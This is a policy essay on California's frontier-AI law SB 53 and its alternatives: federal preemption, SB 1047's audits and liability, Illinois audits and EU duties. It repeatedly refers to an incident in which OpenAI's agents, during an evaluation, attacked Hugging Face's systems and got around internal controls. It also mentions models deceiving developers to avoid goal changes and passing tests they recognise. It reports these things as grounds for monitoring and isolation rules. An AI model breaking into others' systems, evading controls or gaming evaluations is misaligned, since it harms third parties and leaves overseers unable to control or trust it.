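OpenAI fought SB 1047 in 2024 but was less direct about SB 53. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, OpenAI's Chris Lehane sent Governor Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). It asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified immediately, because it had just said it would sign the EU code and had already agreed to federal evaluations.

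The letter never names SB 53, but press accounts treat OpenAI as an opponent of the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company lobbied against it in 2025. The Next Web calls SB 53 a law that OpenAI "once fought", though it reports only that the company withheld its support until Newsom had signed it. Under the letter's proposal, Californians would have lost much of the public disclosure, since developers send their documents under the EU code mainly to the AI Office. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "CEQA for AI innovation" and asked the state to spare small developers, because "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

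By July 2026 OpenAI was presenting the state laws as a success. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until the laws amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. He supported Illinois's audits but warned against "policy creep" and said states shouldn't manage significant national security risks. The post appeared on 15 July, two days after OpenAI's agents finished attacking Hugging Face and five days before the company realised the agents were its own.

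On 21 August OpenAI called for SB 53 to be strengthened, the first major developer to do so, according to The Next Web. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Engadget, it asked that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could amount to a break-in at another organisation. It also asked for the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

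In his September post, Lehane also proposed, "as we advocated in California," that a company whose model breaks into another organisation's protected systems during development or evaluation should give "prompt written notice" to those affected. OpenAI would then have had to tell Hugging Face, which already knew it had been attacked but not by whom. The rule would not have required it to tell OES. Lehane supported reporting other serious incidents to the federal government, but said OpenAI was still working out which ones.

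California legislators received the request in the last days of their session. In September, Lehane listed four bills that had passed and that OpenAI now supported, none of which amended SB 53. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the four.

### A moat around the leaders?

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Staff, monitoring tools and review committees cost money and slow development, and OpenAI can absorb the expense and delay more easily than a newcomer. OpenAI had made the same point about small firms a year earlier, which makes the suspicion somewhat more credible.

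Lehane says frontier rules should bind only the "handful" of well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems, not start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. If California applied the new duties only to large frontier developers, it would largely resolve the concern about small firms. If it applied them to every frontier developer, a young company training its first very large model would have to pay for monitoring before it had much revenue. The published wording of the August request doesn't make clear which of these OpenAI meant.

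A mandate would also help OpenAI against its large rivals, because it would make them pay for better monitoring, as OpenAI was already doing after the attack. Safety rules are supposed to have this effect, since without them a company that skips an expensive precaution gets ahead of one that takes it. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that voluntary restraint could spread, asking whether anyone thought xAI would ever slow down by choice.

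Kimura himself sensibly conceded that the rules might both protect OpenAI from competition and be necessary. OpenAI's motive is a reason to read its drafting closely, particularly the missing duty to report to the state, but monitoring could be a good idea even if the motive were bad. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request. He thought it helped to have OpenAI say that a model can be dangerous before its release, because the idea is still new to many policymakers.

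### What a president can do to a state law

These questions would matter less if the federal government displaced the state laws (preemption). Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, was meant to advance preemption. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. It also told the Commerce Department to identify such laws within 90 days, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

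The order did not and could not cancel SB 53. A president can direct federal agencies, but only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised can override a state statute. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) makes this argument for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that opposes preemption. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also placed the authority with Congress at a legal foundation's event in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The order can still make a state law expensive to keep, through lawsuits and lost grants.

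| Route | What it could do to SB 53 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Direct lawsuits and withhold some grants | In place for a year; repeals nothing |
| Justice Department lawsuit | Persuade a court to strike the law down | Joined a case against Colorado, which replaced its law before a ruling |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | Support an argument that federal rules override conflicting state ones | Proposed in July |
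| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, as its Democratic author is revising it | Displace only weaker state laws | Outline published; full text not released |

The Colorado case is the closest thing to a court test. xAI sued in April 2026 over a state law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that xAI called the law's disclosure demands compelled speech and said Colorado was regulating conduct beyond its borders. A developer could make both claims against California's SB 53. The department's own claim, that the Colorado law violated equal protection by allowing some discrimination in favour of diversity, has no obvious application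 to SB 53.

Colorado rewrote its law in May, so no judge decided either point. Accounts of the task force's first year describe no federal suit against SB 53. The lack of a suit may reflect doubts about winning or a preference for easier targets, so it doesn't show that the law is safe from challenge.

### Congress after the election

The administration wants Congress to restrict state AI laws, but Congress has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The framework would still let states enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. If Congress had adopted it, California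 might have lost SB 53 but kept the older laws it later used to sue OpenAI.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed with a more serious proposal. Their June 2026 draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 30-day breach could have cost $30 million, whereas under SB 53 it is unclear whether a month-long breach counts as more than one violation.

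The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the act would mean the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois were "federalized". For anyone who mainly wants fewer catastrophes, that could be a good trade, since the federal version would be stricter than SB 53. The danger is the freeze. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

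Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte. Her revision would let states keep rules stronger than the federal law and override only weaker ones. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure about AI that helps build its successors, both of which SB 53 handles badly.

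A federal floor could be hard to apply because somebody has to decide whether the state or federal law is stronger. A state law might protect whistleblowers better than the federal act but have weaker audits, and a court would then have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. California avoided this problem with its own cities because a late amendment to SB 53 bars them from regulating frontier models.

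When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a federal minimum standard will probably need President Trump's signature.

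## Would audits, liability or binding safety standards do better?

Many critics of SB 53 want the state to do more than make companies publish documents. Much of what they ask for was in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Hamid Ekbia told Global News Insight that "some accountability was lost" in the rewrite. Laura Caroli of CSIS told the same outlet that under SB 53 a developer would not be liable for a crime its model committed, and would only have "to disclose the governance measures it applied".

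Caroli is right that SB 53 imposes no consequence for harm itself. But a developer can also break the law by ignoring its own framework or lying about its risks, and other laws still apply. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's death without relying on SB 53. Any alternative should therefore get credit only for what it adds to disclosure and those older laws.

### What SB 1047 would have required

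Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, identifies mandatory audits, "kill-switch" shutdown mechanisms and liability for catastrophic harm as the main features of California's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024). The bill used the same computation threshold as SB 53, but covered only models whose training computation also cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

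| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, adopt a safety protocol | Follow the published framework |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer publishes a transparency report |
| Outside check | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required |
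| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt | Within 15 days; three of the four kinds require harm |
| What the Attorney General could win | Damages, punitive damages, court orders and penalties tied to the model's computing cost | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

The penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with $1 billion in training computation, the first penalty could have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. But the state could have sought it only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

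The shutdown duty was narrower than the term "kill switch" suggests. A developer had to be able to stop training a model and shut down every copy it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. A developer also has to know there is a problem before it can use the switch, and OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack had ended.

Wiener claims that SB 1047 would have covered that attack, and he is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that the attack did so.

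The bill's ban on unreasonable risk is less likely to have applied, because it exempted the use of a model exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI was running an evaluation, though a lawyer could dispute whether it was reasonable. The separate duties to secure a model and take reasonable care would have taken effect before training began.

### The veto and the compromise

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to which models the bill covered, how strictly it treated their harmless uses and how little evidence supported it. He did not mention audits, shutdown or damages, and he wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that severe consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". The blogger thezvi found this hard to reconcile with the veto, because he thought the bill mainly required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to publish and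 follow a safety protocol of their own choosing. That description omits the duty of care SB 1047 also imposed, and it fits SB 53 better.

The veto message therefore gives little reason to think that audits or liability would fail. Politics better explains their absence. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the law and that safety and liability provisions were traded away. Wiener said that SB 53 focused on transparency rather than liability, according to Fortune (2025). The trade won some support. Tran lists several opponents of SB 1047 who praised its successor, including Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz. Ekbia told Munoz that he would expect more aggressive measures only if there were a stronger desire to restrain big corporations.

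### What an auditor would check

An audit could test the claims that only the company can now verify. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move away from relying solely on documents that developers write about themselves. From 2028 the law requires a yearly check, which Latham & Watkins (2026) call a compliance audit.

An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor must also describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess the developer's internal controls.

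The audit could answer some questions that outsiders can't, such as whether a developer's current filters are as robust as the original ones. The section also bans materially false statements, so the auditor could compare a published summary of a risk assessment with the full text. A different section of the bill covers incident reports, and the audit would not directly test whether a company had concealed a reportable event.

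The main objection is that a compliance audit checks whether a company kept its promises, not whether those promises were adequate. If a framework commits a developer to very little, a clean audit confirms only that the developer met those few commitments, but readers may still take it as certification of safety. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security arguably applies more to this kind of audit than it did to SB 1047.

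One reply is that auditors could also judge safety. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonable risk, which requires forming a view of how dangerous a model is. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that independent evaluators assess the risks themselves and publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its key claims.

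An auditor who judges safety has the same problem as a developer, because a model that recognises tests can pass them even if it is unsafe. But an auditor can be useful without certifying that a model is safe. The auditor could report that the evidence was too weak to support the company's conclusion, which the company has little reason to admit.

### Access, payment and competence

The engrossed Illinois bill gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits are a reasonable way to protect secrets, but "materials" doesn't clearly include access to test the model. Anthropic's proposal would explicitly give evaluators access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. Apart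 from confidential information, they could generally publish what they found, including concerns about how the company had treated them. OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack much less freedom than Anthropic's proposal would.

The public would see a summary and a redacted copy of the Illinois audit within 30 days of the developer receiving it. Illinois officials might not see much more, since the engrossed bill gives them access to the report "with redactions". SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General the unredacted report on request. Without that access, an official who suspects that a redaction hides a violation has to get the text another way.

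Under the Illinois bill, the developer pays for its own audit. The bill bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor and could hire a more lenient one the following year. States can reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient by punishing those who break the rules. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General fine auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke its auditing rules. A state could also choose the auditor itself and charge the developer for the audit.

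There may not be enough people who can do the audits. Illinois would require an auditor to have employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm that had brought in a few specialists might qualify. BSA, a software trade group, complained that California's SB 813 set few objective minimum qualifications for the bodies that would do such assessments.

This objection is serious for audits of thousands of AI products, but much less so for audits of frontier models. If the Illinois law covers about five developers, it requires about five audits a year, which a few good teams could handle. Keeping those teams independent would be harder, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or may want to.

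Audits have exposed misconduct involving software before. The California committee gives the example of a flight-booking system that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the system listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive, and the company's president did not deny it. An auditor could see that bias in the search results, but a flaw in how an AI developer isolates its test environment might not show up in anything a customer sees. Internal access therefore matters much more for AI audits.

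### California has auditors but no audit

California's audit laws are weaker than some of the publicity suggested. Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026). He also approved AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the state couldn't expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework".

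Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Under SB 813, the state designates independent verification organisations as having the expertise to assess an AI system's risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them, according to CalMatters.

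AB 1405 depends on other laws too. A 2025 version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed applied to audits required by another state law. In July 2026, the Assembly committee wrote that California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI. A later legislature could add one to SB 53 with a short amendment, and by then the state might have a list of auditors ready. Until a legislature adds that requirement, a developer can avoid the new system by not volunteering for an audit.

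The July version of SB 813 made a distinction that is useful for deciding what such an amendment should require. It separated minimum standards, for checking whether a system complies with state law, from advanced ones, for checking whether it goes well beyond the legal minimum. For frontier models, the minimum standards would mostly test whether a company had kept its own promises, while the advanced ones would test whether the risks were acceptable. Under that version, however, failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made anyone liable.

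An earlier draft of the bill offered developers a much larger reward. It would have shielded them from liability for injuries if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified their model, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Such a shield would encourage audits, but if a lenient auditor missed a danger, victims could also lose their claim. The committee's July summary of the bill no longer included the shield.

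### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful even when nobody has read its documents. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on safeguards that would cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. They would prevent $100 million of expected harm, so they are worth buying. The developer would buy them out of self-interest if it had to pay for the whole disaster, but it might not if it faced only SB 53's $1 million penalty, particularly if it had never promised to use them.

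Liability would address the weakness that audits do not, because a company could not avoid it by promising little. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General recover damages if a developer failed to take reasonable care. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models. That would have given companies a reason to match the best protocol in the industry.

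The bill might have added less to existing law than either side assumed. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe it as either creating new duties of care or restating "background legal duties" more concretely. If developers already owe the public reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, the rewrite removed a clearer version of that duty and a public official's power to enforce it, but left liability in place.

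Ordinary lawsuits have three limits that matter especially for catastrophes. One is that victims have to prove what caused the harm. If a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a weapon, the developer will blame the terrorist and argue that he could have learned it elsewhere. In the example above, if the developer thought victims had only a 40% chance of winning, the safeguards would save it an expected $40 million, less than they cost, so it would no longer buy them. Ekbia told Global News Insight that companies sell systems as autonomous while liability for their failures falls on the doctor or soldier who uses them.

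A company also can't pay more than it has. If a $20 billion disaster would bankrupt the developer after it had paid $5 billion, the same safeguards would save it only $25 million in expected damages, even if victims were certain to win. And some harm is too large for any court to compensate, and people killed in a pandemic can't collect damages.

SB 1047 addressed the first two problems. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, could be reliably traced back to the model. Courts could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would have frustrated the recovery of damages. Developers could not have used contracts to shift liability onto customers. These measures would have made liability harder to escape, but they could not have covered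 a disaster that cost more than the whole corporate group could pay.

For the largest disasters, then, the state has to act before the harm occurs. SB 1047 would also have allowed this, by letting the Attorney General seek a court order against a developer that was violating its duties.

Disclosure and liability can reinforce each other. Robert Trager of Oxford told Global News Insight that public insight into companies' practices could make court cases over misuse possible. But companies facing large claims may write down less about their own weaknesses. A legal duty to keep full records, such as the one SB 1047 would have imposed for test results, would limit that response.

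### The lawsuits that ask for a halt

Four groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued the leading AI developers under existing law in November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes their claim that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems".

The nonprofit groups accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance as well as unfair competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. They want a court order that stops the companies developing more advanced models. Such an order would be closer to a safety standard than to an award of damages, and much stricter than any standard a legislature has passed. The case is therefore a poor test of whether the fear of damages makes developers careful.

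Other states have made narrower requests. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

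OpenAI replied to Florida, much as it did to California, that safety policies should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but courts are a haphazard way to make general rules. They decide the cases that plaintiffs bring, and judges in different states could set different conditions for the same model. Companies that dislike that prospect have a reason to accept legislation. California's suit against OpenAI adds to the pressure.

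### Binding duties in Europe

The European Union tries to reduce risk before anyone sues. Gerard de Graaf, its special envoy for digital affairs to the United States, told Global News Insight that the EU's AI Act and code of practice include some transparency but also "obligations of what companies are expected to do". The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

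De Graaf's contrast between the EU and California holds, but it is easy to overstate, because the EU does not specify exactly how safe a model must be and developers still write their own frameworks under its code. The difference is clearest when a company honestly publishes a weak plan and follows it. A California official can do little about that plan under SB 53, while an EU official can say that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risk.

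Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The fines are large enough to matter even to the biggest developers. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to tell whether they make companies more careful or whether officials will use the strongest ones against a popular American product.

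European law may also miss some of the dangers that worry critics of SB 53. Its duties apply to models that developers put on the European market, so they could exclude a model that a Californian company builds and uses only for its own research. The Commission can also withdraw a model from that market more easily than it can stop a training run in San Francisco.

### Would fixed rules age badly?

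The main argument against binding standards is that nobody yet knows enough to write good ones. John Bailey of AEI uses this argument to support starting with transparency. Ball and Ramakrishnan develop it in more detail, writing in July 2025 that the nature of dangerous properties in models was still "murky and contested". Some experiments suggested that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers disagreed about whether models would do the same outside the laboratory. There was also no test that regulators could have used to enforce a rule against "deceptive models".

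Technical rules can also go wrong quickly. Around the time of SB 1047's veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The bill's computation threshold would almost certainly not have covered it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan favor regulating large frontier companies as a whole, including how they handle secret research methods and watch for sabotage by insiders. They say this approach, which determines whom the law covers, is compatible with both strict and light requirements, so it isn't an argument for disclosure alone.

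SB 1047 was also less rigid than this criticism implies. A state agency would have updated the computation threshold every year, with the approval of a new nine-member board. The "reasonable care" standard could also have changed over time, because as better safeguards became common, a developer that ignored them would have found it harder to call its conduct reasonable. This flexibility creates uncertainty, since a company might not learn what reasonable care required until a court ruled. The standard could also be too lenient if every developer was careless in the same way, although the bill treated comparison with competitors as relevant but not conclusive.

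In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was "not obvious" which standards a testing regime should use, and recommended trying out prototypes. The Assembly committee reports that by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted rules modelled on those for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government would block or reverse the release of models that failed. He thought risks that had once seemed abstract were now "clearly here".

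The comparison with aircraft is limited because an engineer can load a wing until it breaks, and the wing, unlike an AI model, won't behave differently when tested. Amodei also runs a company that might meet strict standards more easily than some competitors. But his change of mind is evidence against waiting until the science is complete, because the dangers have grown while the tests remain imperfect.

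Legislators can set some standards before good tests of deception exist. California could now require companies to isolate test environments from the internet, monitor what agents do in them and be able to shut the agents down, with inspectors to check compliance. These are ordinary security measures, and the Hugging Face attack showed what can happen when isolation and monitoring fail. The state could leave the harder question of which capabilities make a model too dangerous to release until it has better evidence.
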